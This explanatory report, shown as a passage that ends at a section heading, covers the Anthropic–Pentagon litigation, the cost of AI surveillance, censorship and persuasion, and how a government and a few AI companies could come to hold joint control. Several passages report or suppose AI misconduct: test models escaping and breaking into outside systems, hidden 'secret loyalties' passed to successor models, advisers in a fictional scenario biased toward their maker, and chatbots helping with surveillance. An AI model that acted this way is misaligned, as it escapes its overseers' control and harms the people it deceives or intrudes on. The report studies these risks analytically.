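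The ultimatum of February 24 is harder to fit into this account. Hegseth threatened the designation if Anthropic rejected a contract term, which suggests that he would not have imposed it if Amodei had signed. Lin answered that the government's lawyers had since undermined that reading by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed, so signing would not have removed the supposed danger. Hegseth probably had both motives. Anthropic's refusal explains why he wanted another supplier, but not why he tried to cut Anthropic off from companies whose dealings with it had nothing to do with the military.

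Lin also found that officials had denied Anthropic due process, because they damaged its reputation and barred it from government work without first giving it a chance to respond. The government had shown no urgency that would excuse this. A warning might have changed the outcome, since Michael's memo rested on the mistaken fear that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model first. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

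Finally, Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252. She read the law as aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. Hegseth also skipped required steps. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Hegseth relied on one by Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The law required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but the six identical letters he sent discussed none.

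Anthropic lost some claims. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had not taken part in the ban or had not made a final decision.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On April 8, the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

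On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once. There had also been a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an ongoing operation overseas. The majority concluded that this had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

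Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. In his view, the Pentagon had satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic about the exclusion and then giving it a fair chance to object. He found no retaliation, concluding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported regulating AI.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, in part over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. At the oral argument in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. She saw no evidence that Anthropic had acted maliciously. Rao, by contrast, described Claude as "a fundamental black box", and Katsas worried that it might not work the way the government wanted.

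### Why the courts disagreed

The difference comes partly from the wording of the two laws. Lin had to decide whether an American company that argued openly with its customer was an "adversary". The D.C. Circuit had to decide only whether "any person" might sabotage Claude or "otherwise manipulate" it, and a company that trains its model to refuse some requests arguably manipulates how it works. But the 2018 definition begins with sabotage and malicious functions, so a court could reasonably read "otherwise manipulate" as covering only similarly hostile acts.

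The courts were also reviewing different actions. Lin considered the president's ban, the order to contractors and the § 3252 designation together, so the officials' angry posts were central evidence of their intent. The D.C. Circuit reviewed the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which was the easiest measure to defend because a government has to be able to choose the software in its own military systems.

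The judges interpreted some of the same facts differently. Lin examined a 2025 incident in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. She gave little weight to the dispute over the military operation, which the government traced to something an unnamed Anthropic executive said to a software vendor. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to how the military had used Claude. The majority in Washington saw both the refusals and the dispute as signs that Claude might fail when the military needed it.

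Both courts could be right about the technology. Anthropic could not switch Claude off during a battle, but it could train a model to refuse certain requests without the Pentagon's tests catching it. Any AI developer could do the same, though, and OpenAI's models are also trained to refuse some requests. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. The majority's reasoning is therefore weakest in explaining why Anthropic in particular was a risk.

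The courts also disagreed about urgency. The 2018 law lets officials delay a warning when national security requires immediate action. Anthropic pointed out that the government wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency. Lin relied on an August 18 D.C. Circuit decision that required officials to warn a company before labeling it a Chinese military company, unless they could show a particular need for speed. She saw no reason to give Anthropic less protection.

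Lin and the majority disagreed at root about how far to trust the Pentagon's predictions. Lin agreed that courts owe officials deference on national security, but she wanted an "articulable basis" for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The majority thought that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job, and that uncertainty about how Claude would behave was enough.

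### Who should set the limits

The best argument for the government is that accountability requires elected officials to make these decisions, because voters can remove a president who misuses autonomous weapons but can't remove Amodei. On this view, if surveillance law is out of date, Congress should change it. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump research group, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In a statement from the institute, senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but says it cannot become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

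A company's veto could keep the military from using software it needs. Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack might not have time to call. Executives at another company could use a veto to withhold software from the defense of an ally they disliked, even if the elected government had decided to defend it.

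This is a strong reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. It does not justify forbidding a boot supplier to use Claude. Anthropic's veto was also weaker than the phrase suggests, because the company could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. The two limits therefore depended on the Pentagon keeping its word.

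Anthropic's strongest argument is that officials who can ruin a supplier for disagreeing in public can remove any limit a private company sets. OpenAI's surveillance clause would be of little use if OpenAI feared the same treatment for insisting on it. Trade groups told Lin that their members feared similar punishment without any findings or hearing. When she asked whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no. In a brief described by Gibson Dunn (2026), 149 former judges argue that ordinary judicial review has no national security exception. Companies that are afraid to refuse an official also cannot check the government, which is one way joint capture could begin.

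So far, officials have not ruined Anthropic. The government cited reports that the company's revenue grew in the spring of 2026, though Lin noted that her injunction was protecting it by then. Officials also still wanted its technology. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. This continued interest weakens the claim that Anthropic is dangerous, but it also shows that a company has some protection against an angry government if its product is useful enough. A smaller supplier that the Pentagon could easily replace would have much less protection.

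### What remains undecided

The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and with contractors' other operations. Even so, lawyers have advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. If enough contractors stop out of caution, Anthropic could lose much of the business that Hegseth had no authority to take away.

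On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request. The full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

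The government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit in April, but both sides agreed to pause the case there until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have decided the appeal. Lin has since held that Anthropic is entitled to a permanent injunction, so a decision on the preliminary one would probably not settle the dispute.

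## How does AI change the cost of surveillance, censorship and persuasion?

Governments used to be unable to hire enough people to read everything their citizens wrote. A cheap AI model can now do the reading for tens of thousands of dollars a day, though it would flag many innocent people. AI changes censorship mainly by making it harder to notice. AI has also become more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations, but most of the persuasive effect fades within months.

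### The price of reading everything

Suppose 100 million people each write 2,000 words a day in messages, emails and posts, or 200 billion words in all. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through 120,000 in an eight-hour shift, so the government would need

200,000,000,000 ÷ 120,000 ≈ 1.7 million readers.

At $5 an hour, they would cost about $67 million a day.

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of a word, so the same writing comes to about 270 billion tokens. In September 2026, OpenAI charged $0.10 for every million tokens read by Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model. The daily bill would be

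270,000 × $0.10 = $27,000.

At Google's price for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the reading would cost $81,000 a day, or half that if the government could wait for the results. A 75-word summary of each person's day would add about $5,000. The best models cost far more. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million tokens, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks AI prices. At that price, the reading would cost $2.2 million a day, still about a thirtieth of the human readers' wages.

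Speech costs more to process than text. Transcribing one hour of speech a day from each of the 100 million people would cost $18 million a day at OpenAI's lowest listed rate, about 670 times as much as reading their text with Luna. A government that ran its own speech recognition software would probably pay much less.

In *AI and Spying*, Schneier (2026) distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and whom they talk to, from spying, which records what they say. Computers made surveillance cheap years ago, but spying on a whole population remained impractical because people had to listen to and interpret the recordings. With AI, officials can search old conversations without a suspect in mind. They could ask who discussed a subject last month, or who plans to attend a protest.

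During the Vietnam War, the US Army used some 1,500 agents to watch civil rights, antiwar and women's groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security, an online journal. At Luna's price, reading 2,000 words a day from each of 100,000 people would cost $27 a day.

These prices cover only reading the text. The government still has to obtain it, and a service like Signal can't provide the text of messages it is unable to read. But Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* points out that the government's foreign intelligence programs already collect vast numbers of Americans' communications, and that the government does not count this as mass domestic surveillance because Americans are not the targets. A contract that bars an agency from using a model for "domestic surveillance" might therefore not stop it from searching those communications,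 or from combining the results with location records bought from data brokers.

### False alarms

Suppose 10,000 of the 100 million people are planning violence. The model flags 90 percent of them, and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else:

0.90 × 10,000 = 9,000 correct flags

0.01 × 99,990,000 ≈ 1,000,000 false flags.

Fewer than one in a hundred of the people the system flags are planning anything, so officers checking the flags would spend most of their time on innocent people. At ten minutes per person, clearing a single day's flags would take about 21,000 officers a full shift. That is far fewer than 1.7 million readers, but it is still a large police force.

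The agency could have a top model reread everything the flagged people wrote, for about $22,000. If the second model had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first model's, about 8,100 correct flags and 10,000 false ones would remain. The mistakes probably would not be independent, because both models could wrongly flag a sarcastic joke or a passage from someone's crime novel.

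AI agents also misidentify people. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tested agents that tried to work out who wrote online posts. In two small sets of Reddit accounts, the agents identified between 25 and 52 percent of the people, and 72 to 90 percent of the names they gave were right. They would probably be wrong more often across a whole country, where many more people resemble each other.

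How much these errors limit a government depends on what it does with the flags. A prosecutor who has to prove a case can do little with a list that is 99 percent wrong. An intelligence agency may use the flags anyway. The National Security Agency's SKYNET program analyzed the phone records of 55 million people to estimate how likely each was to have links to terrorism. An official who only wants to keep people away from a protest may not mind the errors, because people warned by mistake may stay home too.

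Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) describes hypothetical systems that enforce any rule the way speed cameras enforce speed limits, with an immediate fine, and predicts that they would discourage dissent and slow social progress. The evidence on whether surveillance deters dissent is mixed. When Weibo began showing users' locations, critics abroad kept posting, though they had less to fear from the Chinese police than people in China did.

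### Censorship without a deleted post

After Weibo deletes a post, it has to keep finding new copies, and the author may notice the deletion. A chatbot can leave a fact out of its answer without deleting anyone's post, so there are no copies to find and no author to complain. A single change to the model reaches every user.

Chatbots also answer each person separately. Two people who ask the same question may get different answers because of chance, their wording, their earlier conversations or a rule that applies to only one of them, and they can't easily tell which. This makes selective censorship hard to detect. Suppose a provider softened its answers about a polluting factory only for the residents of one county, who make up one in a thousand of its users. If a researcher tested 100 accounts chosen at random, her chance of including even one affected account would be

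1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or less than 10 percent. She would need about 3,000 accounts for a 95 percent chance, and would then probably see only a few odd answers, which she might put down to chance. Audits of Chinese models have found large differences between places and languages, but they did not compare individual users, so they could not have caught this.

Censoring a model has its own difficulties. Musk's changes to Grok took effect within days, but they also led it to praise Hitler. Users can ask a rival company's chatbot the same question and compare the answers, if the rival is not under the same pressure.

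### Persuasion by chatbot

A model that can leave out an argument can also make one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and rated it again. They did not know which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. Compared with that group, people who talked to a persuasive AI moved about 13 points toward its position. The human persuaders did less well:

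| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters lost to the AI even though they chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching, in which they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, did not make them significantly more persuasive.

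AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants mostly could not tell which were false. In three earlier experiments with almost 77,000 people, described by LSE (2025), the most persuasive AI arguments tended to be the least accurate. A government could persuade people with such a model without making it lie, but checking the model's facts would do little to make it more persuasive.

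*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that some models were more persuasive than others, and that the effect of instructing them to use facts varied by model.

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and their colleagues gave people a £1 bonus that they could donate to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21 pence.

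Most of these effects did not last. In September 2026, the researchers questioned 2,782 participants from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect about four and a half months later.

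The experiments measured the lasting 1.9-point shift on an agreement scale, so it cannot be read as 1.9 percent of the vote, and opinions turn out to be a poor guide to actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. But the versions of the AI that changed the most opinions did not win the most signatures. AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, and won signatures mainly from those who already did. A government could therefore find AI more useful for mobilizing its supporters than for converting its opponents.

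Paid participants also gave the AI about 14 minutes of attention, which few voters would give a stranger's text messages. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that put the cost of persuasion at $48 to $75 per voter with AI and $100 with traditional methods, though traditional methods could still reach more people. Writing six 294-word replies with GPT-6.2 Astra costs about 10 cents, so most of the money presumably goes on getting voters into a conversation. A company whose chatbot people already use every day would not have that expense. Repeated conversations might also keep the effect from fading, but the experiments did not test this.

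*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) combined several experiments and found that short warnings reduced AI's persuasive effect by about 48 percent. But a government that used a chatbot for propaganda would have no reason to include a warning, so the people who most need one might not get it.

### The "censor's toolkit"

Alignment research develops ways to make AI models behave as people intend. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that this research is unintentionally building a "censor's toolkit", because its methods work for any set of values. A company can use the same training to make a model refuse to explain how to make a bomb or refuse to discuss a massacre.

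Methods that change a model more deeply cost more. Filtering its training data is the most expensive, while writing a new system prompt costs almost nothing and takes effect immediately. Ball and Hackemann also worry that a strict government with a large market could influence models elsewhere, because it may be cheaper for a company to apply that government's rules to all its users than to maintain separate versions.

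Censors can block foreign chatbots, and Chinese platforms had long lists of banned words before chatbots existed, so censors do not depend on alignment research. The research probably helps them most by making censorship more precise. A crude word filter blocks so much harmless text that users notice, while a model that understands context can leave out one forbidden point and answer the rest of the question normally.

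The main objection to the paper is that the same methods teach models to refuse abuse, including requests to help a government persecute its critics. Ball and Hackemann accept this and do not want the research to stop. They propose that companies disclose their training methods at least to independent auditors, that researchers build standard tests for suppressed information, and that users have competing models to choose from. They also discuss a libertarian view that jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, are a kind of "freedom insurance" for people living under censorship. However, jailbreaks could also help police compile lists of dissidents.

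So far, models' refusals are a weak protection against surveillance. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) found that ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests. The requests were not a representative sample, and some could have been ordinary technical tasks, so the figure does not show how often ChatGPT helps with real abuse. OpenAI can also ban users. In February 2025, it banned apparently Chinese accounts that had used ChatGPT to fix code for a tool that searched social media for human rights protests. A developer cannot cut off users who run an open-weight model on their own computers, and those users can also train the model not to refuse.

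### Fewer people who can refuse

If a government employed 1.7 million people to read messages, any of them could quit, ignore a message or talk to a journalist. Moderators know which subjects are forbidden, analysts know whom the government is watching, and engineers know how the system works. Edward Snowden revealed what the National Security Agency was collecting, and a Weibo censor released thousands of posts he was supposed to review.

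Suppose each reader had a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking something each year. The government could expect about 170 leaks a year. If AI reduced the staff to 50 people with the same odds, the government could expect one leak every 200 years. These odds are invented, and 50 people who understood the whole system might be more likely to leak than a reader who saw only scraps of it. But the government could also choose those 50 people for their loyalty and watch them closely.

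Employees who refuse to work on a program often fail to stop it. In 2017, Google began helping the Pentagon analyze drone images under Project Maven. Employees protested, and Google's contract ended in 2019, but Hussain notes that the wider program continued. By 2026, Palantir's Maven Smart System reportedly included a language model that searched and summarized intelligence reports. Many other employees do the work they are given, as the large number of censorship jobs in China suggests. Still, employees who object can delay a program and tell outsiders that it exists.

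A model could in principle take over some of this role by refusing abusive orders, but whoever controls its training can remove the refusals. Suppliers may also have a commercial reason to remove them. When the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, it counted the model's trained refusals as evidence of a security risk.

### What citizens gain

Low prices also help people who want to check governments and AI companies. An auditor could ask Luna 10,000 questions a day and get answers of about 375 words each for less than $3 a day. If the answers on a subject suddenly became vaguer, she would know when they changed, which a user who asked only once would not. She could have another model compare the answers, just as researchers used one DeepSeek model to look for what another had left out. But she would be testing the version that OpenAI sells to developers, and the ChatGPT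 app may have different instructions and filters.

AI translation weakens the language barrier, which has long helped censors by keeping people from reading foreign reporting. OpenAI charges about $2 to translate an hour of live speech. A journalist abroad could follow a provincial official's speech without an interpreter, and readers in the province could read her article in their own language a minute after it appeared, if it got past the country's internet filter.

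AI can also help people evade censorship, though censors have the same tools. Chinese users already replace banned words with others that sound alike, and a model could keep suggesting new substitutes. A platform's own model may recognize them all, and the platform can recheck old posts whenever the model improves. Users are safer running an open-weight model offline on a laptop, because no company can record their requests and give them to the police, though the model may still have its developer's restrictions.

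Local officials may be the easiest to scrutinize. Transcribing a three-hour council meeting costs 54 cents at OpenAI's lowest rate, so a small newspaper could cover every council in its region and have a model compare what members say with the contracts they approve, if the city publishes them. The model would raise false alarms here too, and a reporter would have to check each one before printing it. The newspaper also can't demand documents the way the police can, so it can't see what the mayor's office wrote to Facebook unless it gets the messages through a public records law, a court or someone inside the office.

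## Could a government and a few AI companies come to hold joint control?

The United States does not have joint capture, in which a government and a few AI companies depend on each other too much to check each other, and outsiders can't check either. Anthropic is suing the federal government, California is suing OpenAI, and in November 2026 voters gave both houses of Congress to the president's opponents. But some of the conditions for joint capture are present. A few companies make the strongest models, officials want access to those models before their public release, and in December two of the companies consulted the government about how much to reveal about a weakness in the internet's security.

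### The argument

The argument that joint capture could happen has four premises:

1. A few companies hold the strongest AI models.
2. The government has powerful means of pressing those companies, and it needs what they make.
3. AI replaces the workers, soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers and owners used to need.
4. Outsiders can't see the arrangement well enough to challenge it.

If all of this is true, the government won't restrain the companies because it needs their models, and the companies won't resist the government because it can ruin them. Too few employees are left to stop a program by refusing to work on it, and judges, legislators and voters don't know what to object to.

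The argument needs every premise. Someone who gave each one a 70 percent chance of coming true, and treated them as independent, would put the chance of all four at

0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24.

They probably aren't independent. For example, a company that fears the government has a motive to keep quiet, and a company that has replaced its staff with AI has fewer people who could talk. If so, the combined chance would be higher than 24 percent, but at most 70 percent.

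### How few companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models. The industry is even more concentrated further down the supply chain. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia had 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

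Competition between AI companies makes joint control harder, because users can switch to a rival's chatbot. But officials can more easily pressure all the companies at once when there are only a few.

Open-weight models are a more durable alternative because no official can recall them. The best are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. They often carry the Chinese government's restrictions, and running a large one still takes chips from the same few suppliers. A delay of some months hardly matters for most purposes, but it matters a great deal for an ability like codebreaking, because whoever has it first can do harm before others can respond.

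The premise would no longer hold if open-weight models caught up, or if several more companies reached the frontier with their own chips. It would be much stronger if one laboratory automated its own research and moved far ahead of the rest. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes that kind of runaway progress as one of the main ways a single developer could gain a lasting lead, but says it might stall or never start.

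### Need on both sides

Officials have already shown that they can bar an AI company from military work and make it suspend foreigners' access to its models. They also want to use the companies' AI. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026). The order concerns cybersecurity, and a month's notice would let a power company look for weaknesses in its systems before attackers had the same model. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) describes a December 2025 meeting where 24 technology companies discussed the Genesis Mission, a presidential order to bring AI into the Department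 of Energy and other agencies.

A government and an AI company that need each other can still quarrel openly, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. Their dependence would prevent all checks only if both sides expected a quarrel to hurt them more than giving way.

A government could eventually share control with a few AI companies if it came to depend on them for tax revenue. 80,000 Hours points out that democratic governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who do the work and pay the taxes. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would have more reason to please the companies than the voters. This is far from true today, since no company earns even 1 percent of the world's economic output.

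This premise would be false if agencies could change suppliers in a few weeks, or if a company could lose the government's goodwill without much harm. Anthropic's experience is ambiguous evidence, because a court order soon protected it from some of the government's measures.

### Rulers who need fewer people

Heads of state have always needed a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, and company chiefs have needed boards and executives. Stead and Hobbs argue that AI could let a leader act without such a coalition. It could also weaken ordinary people, who have kept some say in how they are governed partly because leaders needed them to work in factories and serve in the army.

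Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, of the research organization Forethought, develop this idea in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI that is more broadly capable than people to seize power in an established democracy, and they describe three dangers.

One possibility is AI that is loyal to a leader. If a president ordered troops to occupy the legislature today, thousands of people, from generals to truck drivers, would have to carry out the order, and enough refusals would stop it. Drones and planning systems that engineers had trained to obey the president above the law would not refuse. Building them that way might look routine, because every army teaches obedience to a chain of command. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security describes a chain that runs from the American people through their elected president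 to the warfighter, and also calls constitutional protections non-negotiable. These principles conflict if a president gives an unconstitutional order, and engineers would have to decide in advance which one the software follows.

Another danger is a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve a particular person or group. An executive who controlled training could build one into a model that passed every safety test and worked well for years. If the company used that model to help develop its successors, the model could pass the loyalty on to them, and the army might eventually buy one. 80,000 Hours adds that outsiders would find secret loyalties especially hard to detect if one company had much better AI than everyone else. However, the conspirators could not rehearse the betrayal in realistic conditions without risking exposure, so they could not be sure it would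 work.

A few people in a company or the government could keep exclusive access to an AI system with superhuman skill at hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design, and use it to build up their power until they could stage a coup. They would not need to tamper with the model.

A president and the head of an AI company could do any of this more easily together than alone, because the president has legal authority over the army and the company controls how the AI is trained. But each would have good reason to fear the other. The company could secretly train the AI in the president's weapons to be loyal to the company, and the president could send soldiers to take over the company. This fear might prevent an alliance or break it up.

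One objection is that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Davidson and his colleagues can reply that coups have so far needed many people's help, and that AI might change this. Another objection is that anyone who seized power with AI would have to trust it, and a system whose goals differed from theirs might take power for itself. That risk would deter only cautious plotters.

The premise would be false if armies and government agencies kept enough people in jobs where their refusal would matter, or if AI systems reliably refused unlawful orders, even from the people who control their training.

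### Sudden and gradual concentration

Power can concentrate through a series of lawful steps as well as through a coup, which usually happens on a particular day and lets people know they have something to resist. 80,000 Hours considers two slower forces alongside seizures of power. Some companies might become rich enough to influence or bypass public institutions, and people might lose the ability to understand what is happening, for example because their AI advisers favor the companies that built them.

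The guide illustrates the slow route with a fictional scenario. In 2029, a company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as people can. The American government, afraid of China, puts all US AI development under a classified council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes blocking Apex's merger with a rival, the council's economic models forecast collapse, and the proposal is dropped. The models run on Apex's technology and are subtly biased toward Apex, but nobody else has good enough AI to detect the bias. By 2035, the executives could take over openly but no longer need to.

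Joint control is only a stage in this scenario, which ends with the companies holding more power than the government. The scenario also depends on several large assumptions, including runaway progress in AI and a bias that nobody can find. The merger episode requires fewer assumptions. If officials rely on a company's model to judge that company's merger, they have a problem even when the model is unbiased, because they can't verify that independently.

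Stead and Hobbs count power as extremely concentrated only if a small group gains it through AI, uses it to severely disempower most people, and entrenches the result so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. In their framework, a company could build its lead over years, gain it quickly by automating research, or take control at once by hacking a rival's systems or building AI systems to be loyal to it. Joint capture could fall well short of their definition, for instance if it ended when a new president took office.

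### What outsiders can see

A good deal of information about AI companies becomes public despite their secrecy. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times revealed on September 29, 2026, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Lawsuits have made officials' emails with Anthropic public. Anthropic also had to describe its business to investors before it sold shares, and in its prospectus, which leaked, it warned them of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

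The premise that outsiders cannot see the arrangement would be false if courts, legislators and journalists could regularly obtain the agreements between officials and companies and learn how each side carried them out. At present they can read some of the agreements but know much less about how well the companies keep them, as with the White House Accord.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). The companies promised to set up "four layers of controls and audits", according to the text reproduced in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check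 the monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of fixing any problems.

Outside auditors are a sensible public-safety response to companies whose own tests have gone wrong. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from tests and got into other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

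But the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. In December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed that each company would form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. By the end of January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards in place and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They report to the company's board, and none of the accord's four layers requires a company to publish their findings.

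This arrangement gives the government little formal power, so it is weak evidence that officials control the companies. But the president has praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" and would be embarrassed if an auditor found that they had done it badly. The companies also have a reason to keep the arrangement going, because a failure would strengthen the case for a law. Basu reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated it as a success. A public dispute like this between a signatory and a presidential adviser is a modest check.

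### The cryptography briefing

Two months after the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed a much more secret kind of cooperation with the US government. In a joint statement on December 5, they said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and were unrelated to the newer American standards for quantum-resistant encryption.

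There is a strong reason for secrecy, because replacing encryption takes a long time and a published method of breaking it would help thieves and spies before banks and hospitals had finished. Even Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to complete the change until the first half of 2027.

The secrecy caused problems within days. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies jointly denied an immediate and widespread threat. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, although the companies did not reveal whether their findings affect the mathematics that secures it.

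The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) warns that knowledge of where encryption fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. That is somewhat too strong, because Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government briefed, confirmed the discovery, according to The Record. The companies also worked separately, so another laboratory could probably find the same weaknesses.

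Still, this is a small but real example of the exclusive access that Davidson and his colleagues worry about. The NSA protects American communications and also intercepts foreign ones, so a weakness that it wants Americans to fix may be useful to it elsewhere until then. No public evidence shows that the agency has exploited these weaknesses, but outsiders cannot check. The missing dates are harder to justify than the missing methods. Dates would show how long the companies and the government had known about the weaknesses. They would not teach anyone to break a code, though they might help rivals estimate how good the unreleased models are.

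Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the AI task force, linked the companies' conduct to their promise in the White House Accord to act responsibly. The accord's four layers cover testing and auditing, not what a company may publish. A voluntary promise can come to cover more conduct without anyone rewriting it, especially when officials can punish a company that reads it more narrowly. In this case, there is no sign that either company wanted to publish more.

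### Amodei's proposal

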